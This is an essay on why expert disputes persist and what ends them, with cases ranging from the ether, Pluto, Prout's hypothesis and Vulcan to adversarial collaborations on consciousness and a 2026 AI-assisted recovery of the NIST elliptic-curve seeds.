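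Daniel Stoljar disputes the comparison with science. According to Billon and Vellozzo's *What is the Point of Persistent Disputes?*, he holds that philosophers have used labels such as "the mind-body problem" for quite different questions in different periods. If these questions are counted separately, he argues, many have been answered, and philosophy's record looks much like that of other fields. His point about counting is fair, but it doesn't show that the questions in the 2009 survey are settled, because living philosophers disagree on them.

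Billon and Vellozzo ask whether a dispute that lasts so long can be worth having. They define a persistent dispute as one in which both sides have had time to share their evidence and assess each other's arguments, and the evidence has hardly changed. Competent people should arguably be able to settle such a dispute within a few years. If they can't, they may be using a word in different senses, or each side may be right by a different standard. Or perhaps neither is right, or one is right but can't give the other a reason to accept its view. In all of these cases, further argument won't show who is right.

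They reply that the two sides may really be disagreeing about the best way to understand their subject, and that such disagreements can take a long time to resolve but aren't hopeless. Their example is an eighteenth-century dispute between the mathematicians Jean d'Alembert and Leonhard Euler over which curves could describe a vibrating string, and so over what counts as a function. Mathematicians eventually adopted a much broader definition than d'Alembert's, which proved extremely useful. The example shows that a long dispute can produce a useful result, but mathematicians could test the new definition by what it let them prove, and philosophers may have no comparable test for a definition of free will.

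### Measurements, terms and repeatable tests

The two camps in the Hubble constant dispute were trying to measure the same quantity. Psychologists can't measure cognitive dissonance as directly. They often infer it from a change in attitude, which can have other causes, and they disagree about how much choice a person must feel for dissonance to occur. *Vicarious Dissonance*, a recent meta-analysis, notes that researchers still debate the conditions for dissonance almost 70 years after Festinger proposed the theory.

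Fields that settle disputes faster also have terms that keep their meaning throughout a dispute. "Ulcer" meant the same thing in 1994 as in 1983, whereas Phillips would now divide "mental imagery" into two kinds.

Psychologists have also had trouble reproducing their results. *Can a Good Theory Be Built Using Bad Ingredients?* describes a project in which 270 researchers repeated 100 studies from three leading psychology journals and reported in 2015 that only about a third had replicated. Before then, a psychologist could often dismiss a failed replication as incompetent. John Bargh did so when another team couldn't reproduce one of his results, according to *Concerns About Replicability Across Two Crises in Social Psychology*. After more teams failed to reproduce other findings of his, psychologists came to agree that incompetence wasn't the explanation.

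Economists are in between. They mostly agree on how to count jobs and homes, and their terms are fairly stable, but they can't rerun a decade with a different policy. Philosophers usually lack both the measurements and the tests. This is partly because, as Chalmers notes, questions tend to stop being called philosophy once people find a reliable way to answer them. Physics and psychology began as parts of philosophy.

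A dispute's field is therefore only a rough guide to whether it will be settled. The 39 laboratories answered a narrow question about one experiment, using a stated procedure and an agreed scale. If an AI system had predicted that choice would make no difference in that experiment, its trainers could have marked the prediction correct in 2024, but they still could not grade a claim that dissonance theory is false.

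## How often are the concepts in a dispute abandoned?

Psychologists may one day stop using the term "cognitive dissonance", or split it into several narrower ones. If they do, the claim that dissonance theory is false may never be graded, because nobody will be asking the question in that form. Scientists have already abandoned or revised concepts that once looked far more secure. Physicists dropped the ether, the substance they thought light travelled through. Astronomers redefined "planet", and chemists found that "atomic weight" had covered several different things.

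The table below takes one question from each of these cases and two more from astronomy, worded as an expert at the time might have asked them. It scores a reasonable answer to each question by what scientists believe today. "Void" means the question assumed something false, so no answer could be right.

| Question | Answer at the time | Score today |
|---|---|---|
| 1887: How fast does the earth move through the ether? | About 30 km a second | Void |
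| 2000: Will astronomers find a tenth planet by 2010? | Yes | Right in 2005, wrong since August 2006 |
| 1815: Are atomic weights whole multiples of hydrogen's? | Yes | Wrong for many elements, nearly right for single kinds of atom |
| 1845: Does an unseen planet disturb the orbit of Uranus? | Yes | Right |
| 1860: Does an unseen planet disturb the orbit of Mercury? | Yes | Wrong |

### The ether

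By the 1880s almost all physicists thought that light was a wave, and they assumed that a wave needs something to travel in, as sound needs air. They called what light travels in the ether, and it had to fill all of space, since light reaches us from the stars. The earth circles the sun at about 30 kilometres a second, so it ought to be moving through the ether at roughly that speed.

In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the earth's motion through the ether. Their instrument split a beam of light, sent the two halves along paths at right angles, and brought them back together. A swimmer takes longer to go up a river and back than to go the same distance across it and back, and light should do the same in a stream of ether. For a path of length L, the delay is about Lv²/c³, where v is the speed of the earth and c the speed of light. Since v is a ten-thousandth of c, over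 11 metres one half of the beam should fall behind the other by about a fifth of a wavelength. Turning the instrument by 90 degrees swaps the paths and doubles the effect, so the pattern of light and dark bands should have shifted by about 0.4 of a band's width. Michelson and Morley saw a shift of less than a twentieth of that.

Physicists still believed in the ether. Michelson thought he had refuted one theory about it, in which the ether stays still while the earth moves through it. In George Stokes's rival theory, the earth drags the nearby ether along, but that was hard to reconcile with the yearly shift in the stars' positions that Bradley reported in 1729. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz then separately suggested that objects shrink in the direction of their motion through the ether, by just enough to hide the effect Michelson had looked for. By 1904 Lorentz had worked this into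 a theory in which experiments could hardly ever reveal the ether.

In 1905 Albert Einstein derived the same equations from two principles, that the laws of physics are the same for everyone who moves at a steady speed and that everyone measures the same speed for light. He wrote that the ether would prove "superfluous". His theory and Lorentz's predicted the same results, so no measurement could decide between them. Most physicists gradually stopped using the ether because they did not need it, but Lorentz still believed in it when he died in 1928.

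The answer of 30 kilometres a second is therefore neither too high nor too low, since it describes motion relative to something that doesn't exist. The same is true of "zero", which Stokes's followers would have answered and which the instrument seemed to show. Only questions that depend on the ether existing are void in this way. "Does the ether exist?" has an answer, which is no. A prediction of how far the bands would move could have been graded in 1887, and nothing since would have changed the grade.

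### Pluto

In 2005 astronomers found Eris, an icy body far beyond Pluto. According to National Geographic's *Pluto Got Demoted 20 Years Ago* (2026), Eris is slightly smaller than Pluto but about 25% more massive. NASA announced it as the tenth planet. Astronomers already knew of thousands of smaller icy bodies near Pluto's orbit, so the International Astronomical Union (IAU) had to decide which bodies count as planets.

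The International Astronomical Union's first draft definition of a planet, in August 2006, would have added three planets to the existing nine: Eris, the asteroid Ceres and Pluto's moon Charon. The AAS Division for Planetary Sciences (2006) told its members that many astronomers feared dozens more would follow. On 24 August the union adopted a different definition. A planet in our solar system now has to orbit the sun, be nearly round because of its own gravity, and have "cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit", which Pluto has not done.

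The definition of a planet passed by a majority so large that nobody counted it, according to the IAU's press release (2006). The votes on Pluto itself were closer. Members voted 237 to 157, with 17 abstentions, to make it the model for a new class of objects, and rejected a proposed name for the class by 186 to 183. According to *Pluto Demoted*, a Space.com report, 424 astronomers took part, or about 5% of the union's members. The report quotes Alan Stern, the leader of NASA's mission to Pluto, who expected his colleagues to overturn the decision.

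The argument over whether Pluto is a planet continues. In August 2026 the head of NASA, Jared Isaacman, wanted to make Pluto a planet again, according to ntv's *Nasa-Chef entfacht Streit um Planetenstatus von Pluto neu* (2026). The International Astronomical Union's 2006 definition requires a planet to have cleared its orbit, but Ravi Kumar Kopparapu, a planetary scientist at NASA, told National Geographic that even Earth and Jupiter haven't done this. The definition also leaves out the roughly 6,000 planets known around other stars, for which the union adopted a separate working definition in 2018.

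In 2000, an astronomer might have predicted that somebody would find a tenth planet. The discovery of Eris would have made that prediction look right in 2005, and it would still have been right under the first draft of the 2006 definition of a planet. About a week later, the final definition made it wrong, though nobody had learned anything new about Eris in the meantime. A prediction that astronomers would find something beyond Neptune more massive than Pluto would have been right throughout.

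### Prout's whole numbers

In 1815 the English doctor William Prout noticed that many elements seemed to have atomic weights that were whole multiples of hydrogen's. He then suggested that all elements were built from hydrogen. Chlorine was an exception, at about 35.5. Prout's supporters supposed that the samples were impure, but purer samples and better balances made the discrepancy clearer. Jean Stas, a Belgian chemist who at first had some sympathy for the idea, made the best measurements of the time and by 1860 considered it an illusion.

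Chemists still had to explain why so many atomic weights were close to whole numbers. In 1901 the physicist Robert Strutt calculated that the probability of this happening by chance was at most one in a thousand.

The explanation came about a century after Prout's paper. In 1913 Frederick Soddy introduced the term "isotopes" for atoms of the same element that differ in weight. Francis Aston soon found a way to separate them by mass, and showed that chlorine is a mixture of atoms of weight 35 and 37. It has about three of the lighter atoms for each heavier one, so their average weight is (3 × 35 + 37)/4 = 35.5. Chemists had measured this average very precisely. Purification could not have helped them, because isotopes of an element behave almost identically in chemical reactions.

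Even single isotopes don't quite fit Prout's rule. A helium atom weighs about 0.7% less than four hydrogen atoms, because its particles gave off energy, and so lost mass, when they joined. The number of protons and neutrons in an atom is exactly a whole number, but nobody in 1815 could have asked about it.

Measurement errors in physics usually shrink over time, so later judgments of a claim tend to be more accurate. But for a century, more accurate measurements strengthened the case against Prout's hypothesis. A careful examiner in 1860 would have judged it simply wrong, with better evidence than an examiner in 1820.

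### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted. Urbain Le Verrier assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet must be. In September 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope at the spot and found Neptune within one degree of it.

Mercury's orbit posed a similar problem. Its long axis slowly turns, and in 1859 Le Verrier reported that it was turning by 38 arcseconds a century more than the known planets could explain. (The modern figure is 43.) He again proposed unseen matter, this time between Mercury and the sun. A country doctor reported seeing a small planet cross the sun's disc, and Le Verrier accepted the observation. Astronomers looked for the planet, named Vulcan, at eclipses for decades. Some thought they had seen it, but nobody could confirm a sighting. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity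 accounted for the 43 arcseconds without an extra planet.

In 1860 nobody could tell that Le Verrier's method would fail the second time. His success with Neptune was a good reason to believe in Vulcan, and the failed searches proved little at first because an object so close to the sun would be hard to see. In an essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970), the philosopher Imre Lakatos imagined an astronomer who keeps explaining away his failure to find a predicted planet. He blames a weak telescope, then a cloud of dust, then a magnetic field that disturbs the instruments, and at each step he might have made a great discovery.

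Physicists face the same choice today. The outer parts of galaxies rotate faster than the gravity of their visible matter would explain. Most physicists infer that unseen "dark matter" exists, while a minority would change the law of gravity.

The answer about Mercury is wrong but not void, because "planet" still has a meaning and there is no planet there. A theory can fail completely and still leave a question with a clear answer, so it is hard to estimate from lists of failed theories how often questions become void.

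### Laudan's list and Mizrahi's samples

The best-known list of failed theories is in the philosopher Larry Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), which names twelve that were successful in their day. They include two versions of the ether, the crystal spheres thought to carry the planets, the four humours of ancient medicine, phlogiston (a substance that burning things were thought to give off) and caloric (a fluid thought to be heat). Laudan was arguing against the view that a theory's success is a sign of its truth. He guessed that for every successful past theory whose central terms still refer to something real, there were half a dozen whose terms don't, which would be a failure rate of about 86%.

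Critics replied that Laudan had picked his examples to make a point, so his list can't show how often theories are abandoned. Mizrahi, in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, tried to estimate that rate by random sampling. He searched Oxford dictionaries of physics and chemistry and a companion to the history of modern science for entries containing "theory", "entity" or "posit". From the 1,046 results he drew 40 at random. He classed 32 as accepted, five as debated and three as abandoned: the ether, absolute space and epigenesis. In similar earlier samples of 40 theories and 40 laws, he found far more still accepted than abandoned.

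Three in 40 is 7.5%, although with so small a sample the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 20%. This result is far from Laudan's guess, but the sources are biased towards concepts that survived. A dictionary of chemistry explains the terms that chemists use, and includes only the most famous of those they have dropped. Many of the surviving entries, such as "enzyme" and "oxidation", were also already unlikely to be abandoned when the dictionaries appeared.

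The labels are open to question too. Biologists now accept the basic idea of epigenesis, that an embryo forms its parts gradually instead of starting out as a tiny complete animal. "Jumping genes" are listed as debated, although biologists have accepted for decades that some genes move about.

Mizrahi also searched recent journal articles for things that scientists "posit". He found 32 current ideas in fifty results from the life sciences and 42 in fifty from physics, and compared them with the twelve on Laudan's list. The comparison shows very little, because articles published since the 1980s will mostly mention ideas that were current when they were written.

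Mizrahi's 7.5% covers concepts that scientists dropped but leaves out most of those they redefined or split, which can also make old questions hard to score. He counts a term as a survivor if scientists still accept the thing it names, so "atom" survives even though physicists have changed their minds about almost everything about atoms. K. Brad Wray, another philosopher, has pointed out that "planet" meant a wandering star to Ptolemy and a body that orbits the sun to Copernicus. Mizrahi answers that a word can keep referring to the same thing while people's descriptions of it change. That may be true of atoms, but it wouldn't help anyone grade the prediction of a tenth planet.

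His timelines suggest that a concept can last for decades before scientists abandon it. Phlogiston lasted about 77 years, from 1703 to 1780, and caloric about 67, from 1783 to 1850.

### Species names and research topics

Biologists keep much better records of the names they discard. They usually reject a species name because they decide that it refers to the same species as an older name. The same happens to larger groups, and the best-known example is the genus *Brontosaurus*. Othniel Marsh named *Apatosaurus* in 1877 and *Brontosaurus* in 1879. In 1903 Elmer Riggs concluded that they belonged to the same genus, so biologists kept the older name. In 2015 another team argued that they were separate genera.

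In 2002 the palaeontologist John Alroy worked out how to allow for both kinds of change. If biologists each year reject a share x of the accepted names and revive a share y of the rejected ones, they eventually revive as many names as they reject, and the share of names that count as valid settles at y/(x + y). If they reject 2% and revive 1%, for example, one third of names end up valid.

Alroy applied this method to fossil mammals from North America. Biologists had already rejected 31% of all proposed names, and the method estimated that the share would eventually reach 50%, according to the University of Bristol. He told Times Higher Education that the method estimates what share biologists would reject "given an infinite amount of debate". *Skeletons in the Closet*, a conference abstract with preliminary figures from about 5,200 names, gives a lower estimate of at least 42%.

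These rates vary widely between groups. The University of Bristol cites rejection rates of 7% to 80% for names among groups of insects and 33% to 88% among seed plants. The rates also depend on who chose the names. In *Skeletons in the Closet*, 26% of one prolific author's names were valid, compared with 82% of another's. Among the North American ground beetles that Thomas Casey named and later specialists re-examined, only 13.1% of his names are still valid, according to the *Catalogue of Geadephaga (Coleoptera, Adephaga) of America, north of Mexico*.

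A rejected species name doesn't make every question about the species void. Biologists can apply a claim about the size of *Brontosaurus* to *Apatosaurus* instead. But a question about how the two differed would be void if Riggs was right, and a count of dinosaur species from 1900 would be wrong even if it missed no fossils.

To measure how whole topics decline, Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2025) followed 28,504 small subfields of biomedicine in *Limited diffusion of scientific knowledge forecasts collapse*. They compared the citations to each subfield with those of two years earlier, adjusted for differences between subfields, and counted a collapse if the change was among the worst 0.5% of all changes. By that standard, 4,480 subfields (16%) had collapsed by the end of 2019. The number fell to 2,297 (8%) with a cut-off of 0.25%, and to 918 (3%) with a cut-off of 0.1%. Some changes will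 always be among the worst 0.5%, so this method would find collapses even if scientists never abandoned anything.

In any case, it measures attention, which can collapse because a question has been answered. One of their examples is the claim that stem cells could regrow damaged heart muscle, which drew hundreds of citations within a few years. Other laboratories failed to reproduce the results, and in 2018 Harvard Medical School and a Boston hospital recommended retracting more than 30 papers by Piero Anversa's group. The subfield shrank, but its terms kept their meaning, and the original claim is now considered wrong.

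Falling citations can be a sign of success. In *The Development of Facticity*, Du, Sui and colleagues traced keywords through 65 million publications and compared how often papers mentioned a concept with how often they cited the first ten papers on it. Some concepts, such as "recurrent neural network" (a type of AI model), became so familiar that researchers used the term more but cited those early papers less. Someone counting only citations could mistake such a concept for one that scientists had dropped. They would also group it with the theories Meehl described, which fade because researchers get bored with them.

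None of these studies started from a sample of disputes, so they don't show how often a dispute ends because its concepts were abandoned. Terms that experts fight over are probably abandoned more often than the average dictionary entry, but perhaps less often than the names of fossil mammals, which often rest on a few teeth. Greenwald's 13 controversies in psychology are closer to the right kind of sample, and none of them had ended this way by 2012. But if one dispute in five ended this way, a sample of 13 would still contain no such case about one time in 18. Anyone who builds a test or a training set from old expert questions should therefore expect some of the questions to be void, but cannot yet know how many.

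### Are today's ideas safer?

In a 2006 book, the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists have often failed to think of all the serious alternatives to their theories. The theory that later won would have fitted the existing evidence about as well as the accepted one, but nobody had thought of it yet. For example, in the 1870s James Clerk Maxwell, who had shown that light is an electromagnetic wave, wrote that there could be no doubt that space was filled with a material substance, the ether. Physicists compared one kind of ether with another, but it didn't occur to them that a wave might need no medium.

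Other philosophers accept much of this history but think that the useful parts of old theories tend to survive. *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses one of their favourite cases, Augustin Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface reflects. Fresnel derived them in the 1820s with the ether in mind, and physicists still use them. Stanford (2003) called such defences "Pyrrhic victories". Today's physicists can see that the equations were the useful part because they know which part survived, whereas Maxwell would have said that the ether was essential.

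Ludwig Fahrbach gave a more optimistic argument in 2011. Scientific output has grown so fast that about half of all scientific work dates from the last 15 to 20 years, and three quarters from the last 30 to 40. Every theory on Laudan's list had been abandoned more than a century earlier, when scientists had done less than 5% of the work done so far. Today's leading theories have survived far more testing, so he thinks the old failures are a poor guide to whether today's theories will last.

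Wray objected that with steady growth of this kind, scientists could have said the same at almost any time. A physicist in 1890 could have pointed out that most research was recent and that the ether had survived all of it. Fahrbach can answer that the total amount of evidence matters, and that there is much more of it now. But a paper that relies on an idea doesn't necessarily test it. Thousands of papers could have assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis without making it any more likely to be true. Large fields may also keep their central ideas for reasons other than evidence. Johan Chu and James Evans examined 1.8 billion citations and found that in fields with many papers, new work struggles to get noticed unless it refers to work that is already widely cited. Their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, calls this "ossification of canon".

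In a 2022 book, Peter Vickers proposes a test that outsiders can use to identify "future-proof" science. An idea passes if at least 95% of the relevant scientists would state it as a fact without hedging, and if those scientists form a large, international and diverse community. The ideas that continents move and that smoking causes cancer both pass. Vickers argues that no idea that met this standard has ever been overturned.

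The test is sensible but strict, and it would exclude most of the answers people want from experts. Even the near-unanimous view of rent ceilings in the 1976 survey of economists would fail, because it includes economists who agreed only with provisos, and everyone surveyed was from one country. The historical record behind the test is also thin, because large, international and diverse research communities have existed for less than a century, so most of the ideas that pass have had little time to fail. Almost every physicist in 1890 would have vouched for the ether, and it would have been kept off Vickers's list mainly because there were so few physicists, most of them in Europe.

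## What ends a dispute, and can it be made to end sooner?

Albert Michelson never detected the ether, but he won the 1907 Nobel Prize in Physics for his optical instruments and the measurements he made with them. Prizes for method are more common than one might expect. Greenwald studied 13 controversies in psychology, most of which had outlasted decades of argument between rival theories. To find out what other sciences value, he classed all 77 Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry and medicine from 1991 to 2011 as awards for theory or for method.

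| Prize | Method | Theory | Share for method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 20 | 8 | 71% |
| Chemistry | 22 | 4 | 85% |
| Medicine | 21 | 2 | 91% |
| All | 63 | 14 | 82% |

The count is only weak evidence about how disputes end. Greenwald did all the classifying himself, and he defined "method" broadly enough to include Stanley Prusiner's prize for discovering prions, infectious proteins whose existence many biologists had disputed. The committees may also favour practical work, because Alfred Nobel's will lists discoveries, inventions and improvements as grounds for a prize, but not theories.

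Still, the disputes in physics and earth science also ended after researchers got new data. Geologists accepted that continents move after ships had surveyed the sea floor, and astronomers agreed on a Hubble constant near 70 after they had a telescope in space. Theory often helped by showing researchers what to look for. Vine and Matthews predicted the magnetic stripes on the sea floor before the best survey found them, and Bell showed that an argument about quantum mechanics could be tested by experiment.

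### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

Sometimes an untried idea can settle a dispute without a new instrument. In October 2026 an AI model answered a question that had bothered some people since 2000. That year the US standards agency NIST adopted ECDSA, a method for signing digital messages so that others can check who sent them. ECDSA uses elliptic curves, which are equations with certain fixed numbers. To choose those numbers, the designers took an arbitrary "seed", scrambled it with a procedure that nobody can practically reverse, and used the result.

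The seeds came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which didn't explain them. If the agency knew of a weakness that affected a few rare curves, it could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve. The suspicion had some basis, since the NSA did put a backdoor in a different standard, for generating random numbers, as Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*.

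Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) repeats the best-known explanation for the seeds of NIST's elliptic curves, that NSA employee Jerry Solinas scrambled a joke sentence, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Solinas couldn't remember the exact words, and he died in 2023. Later that year the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for finding the sentence. According to a passage in Schneier's *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (2023), finding the source would be "a pretty devastating blow" to the theory that someone had rigged the curves.

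Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the joke sentence, and that the model solved it in under 30 minutes. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that somebody had started with the computer's clock time. Valsorda (2026) reproduced the published seeds with his own version of the procedure, as he describes in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. The seed for P-256, a widely used curve, dates from 16 August 1997 at 01:52:34 UTC.

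This left the NSA too few choices to rig the curves in the way critics had described. In 2017 Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had outlined a technique that would have needed about 2^70 seeds to choose from. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, and Valsorda generously allowed the agency 16 candidates for each. That makes about a billion choices, or 2^30, a trillion times too few.

The procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and nobody knows why the agency skipped the others. With a billion choices, the agency could also have picked a curve with a weakness that affects one in a million, although outside cryptographers would probably have noticed a weakness that common. The discovery has no bearing on weaknesses that all elliptic curves might share.

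Valsorda writes that practitioners had no serious concerns about the curves even before the discovery, and that the suspicion appealed mainly to non-specialists, so experts were never seriously divided. The case still shows one kind of delay that AI can remove. The evidence had been public since 2000, and a computer can check a billion possibilities quickly, but people had been looking for a sentence because that was what Solinas remembered. The antibiotic trials for ulcers were also possible decades before anyone ran them, but if an AI system had suggested one in 1960, it would still have taken a year to see whether the ulcers came back.

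### When a leading scientist dies

The deaths of opponents can't fully explain how new scientific ideas win. The physicist Max Planck thought they did, because scientists rarely persuade their opponents and a new idea has to wait for younger people who grew up with it to replace them. But it took only about five years for most earth scientists to accept that continents move, which is too short a time for deaths to explain the change. Several studies also looked for evidence that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary ideas, and found little.

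In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of Planck's idea on ordinary research. From a list of 12,935 leading life scientists in the United States, they identified the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at an average age of 61. They used an algorithm to find the articles closest in subject to each paper these scientists had led in their last five years, and treated each set of articles as a small subfield. This produced 3,076 subfields, which they compared with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientist was still alive.

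After the death, the number of papers by the scientist's former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%, and those among the most cited 1% of all papers rose by about 38%. The extra papers came mostly from people who had not worked in the subfield before. These newcomers didn't publish more in total, so they had presumably moved from other topics.

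Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge such eminent scientists. More newcomers arrived when the scientist who died had been especially prominent, which supports this explanation. The famous scientists don't seem to have kept outsiders away by controlling money or journals. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that assess federal grants, and only three edited journals. There is weaker evidence, though, that fewer newcomers came when the dead scientist's close collaborators had influence over grants.

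So a leading scientist can slow the arrival of new ideas, but the study doesn't show that the new ideas were right or the old ones wrong. It counts papers, grants and citations, and doesn't record which claims were in dispute. Azoulay and colleagues warn that the newcomers' results don't necessarily contradict the field's earlier beliefs, and another of their measures suggests that the new work mostly left earlier approaches in place. The newcomers may have answered the old questions, or lost interest and turned to different ones.

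An observer who checked only the majority view could easily mistake such a change for a verdict, even if nobody had been persuaded.

### The Durban Declaration

Scientists sometimes try to end a dispute by declaring it over. In 2000 South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, doubted that HIV causes AIDS, and he had appointed sceptics to an advisory panel. That July, just before an international AIDS conference in Durban, more than 5,000 scientists and doctors signed a declaration that HIV causes AIDS. The signatories came from over 80 countries and called the evidence "clear-cut, exhaustive", according to Walgate's *5000 scientists tell President Mbeki "HIV causes AIDS"*.

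The declaration stated what most experts already believed. Researchers had discovered the virus in 1983, and most specialists accepted it as the cause within a few years. The best-known opponent, the molecular biologist Peter Duesberg, had argued since 1987 that it was harmless. When the declaration came out, Times Higher Education reported that the dissidents were "hopelessly outnumbered". The declaration didn't persuade Duesberg, who was still publishing against the accepted view in 2011.

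They didn't quickly persuade Mbeki's government either. It began offering antiretroviral drugs widely through public hospitals only in 2004. In 2008 Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard estimated that more than 330,000 people had died because the drugs were introduced so slowly.

The astronomers who voted on Pluto in 2006 were deciding what to call a planet, so they could make their answer correct by adopting it. Whether a virus causes a disease doesn't depend on a vote. Outsiders can still learn from a declaration that a dispute is one-sided, which is hard to judge from a debate with one speaker on each side. But they can't tell from 5,000 signatures how many experts refused to sign. Scientists also rarely sign a statement unless somebody powerful disagrees with them, so a search for declarations would miss nearly all settled questions.

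### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and agree in advance which results would support each side, instead of running separate experiments and criticising each other's, as they usually do. An early example concerned whether people work harder towards goals they have helped to set. Miriam Erez had found that they do, while Gary Latham had found that helping to set the goals makes little difference. In 1988 they published joint experiments, with Edwin Locke as mediator, and traced much of the conflict between their earlier results to the instructions they had given participants. Latham had given people a reason for the goals he assigned, while Erez had just told them what the goals were.

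Researchers have since tried adversarial collaboration on subjects from parapsychology to the risks of AI, but it is still rare. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, found only 18 projects. They contacted all 87 participants, and 29 people from 13 projects replied. About 34% of the respondents reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One person in the last group said the studies had shown when their collaborator's intuition holds and when their own does.

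Clear winners were rare. No one said the results had favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponents hadn't changed their minds enough. One person who had refereed several projects had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but added that the results hadn't justified a complete change, since they tended to show that both sides had exaggerated.

The participants were still mostly pleased. They found the work harder than an ordinary project, mainly because agreeing on methods took so long, but 27 of the 29 would do it again, nine of them only under certain conditions. None rated the result worse than their usual research.

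These answers probably make the method look better than it is. Everyone who replied came from a project that had been published or was close to it, and nobody who had abandoned one replied. People who lost may also have been less willing to take part. Isch and colleagues relied on participants' memories instead of recording their beliefs before and after. They suggest that people who suspect their theory is weak may avoid such projects. If so, adversarial collaboration will be hardest to arrange in the disputes it could settle most clearly.

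### Two theories of consciousness

The largest adversarial collaboration so far compared two theories of how the brain produces consciousness. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a network influence one another, which its supporters place mainly in the back of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, plays a central part.

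The Cogitate project tested two theories of consciousness, global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023), who included leading supporters of both theories, set out the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. Researchers who backed neither theory collected and analysed the data. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

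The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each for between half a second and one and a half seconds. Most of them did so in a brain scanner, and 34 were patients who had electrodes inside their skulls. The two sides had agreed on three main predictions:

| Question | Integrated information | Global workspace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which areas hold information about the image? | The back of the cortex is enough | The prefrontal cortex must hold it too | Both held the type of image, but the prefrontal cortex mostly lacked its orientation |
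| What happens while the image lasts? | Activity at the back continues throughout | The prefrontal cortex responds briefly when the image appears and again when it disappears | Activity continued at the back. The prefrontal cortex responded at the start but generally not at the end |
| Which areas synchronise? | Areas within the back, throughout | Areas that recognise types of image, with the prefrontal cortex | No lasting synchrony at the back, but some between frontal areas and early visual ones |

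Each theory therefore got something right and failed on a point its supporters had agreed was important. Supporters of integrated information theory thought the electrodes might have covered too little of the brain to pick up the synchrony. Supporters of the workspace theory suggested that participants had paid little attention to the moment an image vanished. They also objected that participants had clearly seen every image, so some of the activity at the back of the brain could have been unconscious.

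The missing prefrontal response when the image vanished is hard to dismiss as a failure of measurement. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later paper on how researchers measure consciousness, points out that other areas did respond at that moment, and that the same prefrontal sites had responded strongly when the image appeared. But the neutral researchers didn't declare a winner, and neither side had to give up its theory. Ferrante and colleagues had acknowledged from the start that the experiment tested each theory's claim about where in the brain consciousness occurs, and that supporters could change that claim and keep the theory's central idea.

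The joint project did not end the hostility either. In September 2023, a few months after the first results, 124 researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience, and others defended the theory. Unlike the Durban declaration, this letter came while the experts were still divided, and it seems only to have made them angrier.

In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that within 25 years researchers would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain. Koch conceded and handed over the wine in June 2023, at the New York meeting where the Cogitate team presented its first results. He offered to make the same bet for another 25 years.

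The bet ended on time because Chalmers would win by default if there was no clear answer by the deadline. People can use the same kind of deadline to check an AI system's claims. If the claim is that scientists will agree on something by a given date, people can grade it on that date even if scientists are still arguing, provided somebody can judge whether they agree. But the grade shows only whether the prediction about agreement was right. Koch and Chalmers settled their bet and still don't know how the brain produces consciousness.

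In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan another test of the two theories, this time in monkeys and mice, again with supporters of each theory on the team.

### Fifteen teams at a neuroscience conference

Bringing the two sides together before anyone plans an experiment takes fewer resources. *Generative Adversarial Collaborations* (Blohm, Peters and colleagues, 2024) describes 15 teams that did this, formed over four years through a conference on computational neuroscience. Each team published a proposal for comment, held a workshop of three or four hours, and was encouraged to write a joint paper on how to resolve the disagreement.

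Many teams found that their two sides had been using words such as "representation" or "generalization" differently. Occasionally this explained the entire disagreement, and some controversies largely disappeared. More often the team had to break a vague term into several precise ones, which settled at most part of the argument. Regular online discussions over months were much more useful than a single long meeting, because people had time to think between discussions.

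Blohm and colleagues, who ran the programme, don't say how many of the 15 disputes disappeared, how many reached a test, or how many ended with a verdict. They report that it was hard to get people to change their views. But even a few disputes over words would be worth catching early. People meeting in 1860 could have found that two sides meant different things by the same words, though they couldn't have discovered the isotopes that explained Prout's whole numbers.

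### Time to a test and time to a verdict

A dispute can be slow to end because the two sides can't agree on a test, the test takes years, or the losers won't accept the result. Astronomers arguing over Andromeda only had to wait for a measurement, since both sides knew what a large distance would mean. After the 39-laboratory test of cognitive dissonance, critics questioned how free the students had felt. If those critics had helped design the study, they could have said beforehand how large the difference in felt freedom between groups had to be.

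Adversarial collaboration mainly helps opponents agree on a test, though even that can be slow. The Cogitate researchers began planning in 2018 and published their final results seven years later. But supporters of the two theories had already worked largely in parallel for more than a decade, and might well have continued to do so.

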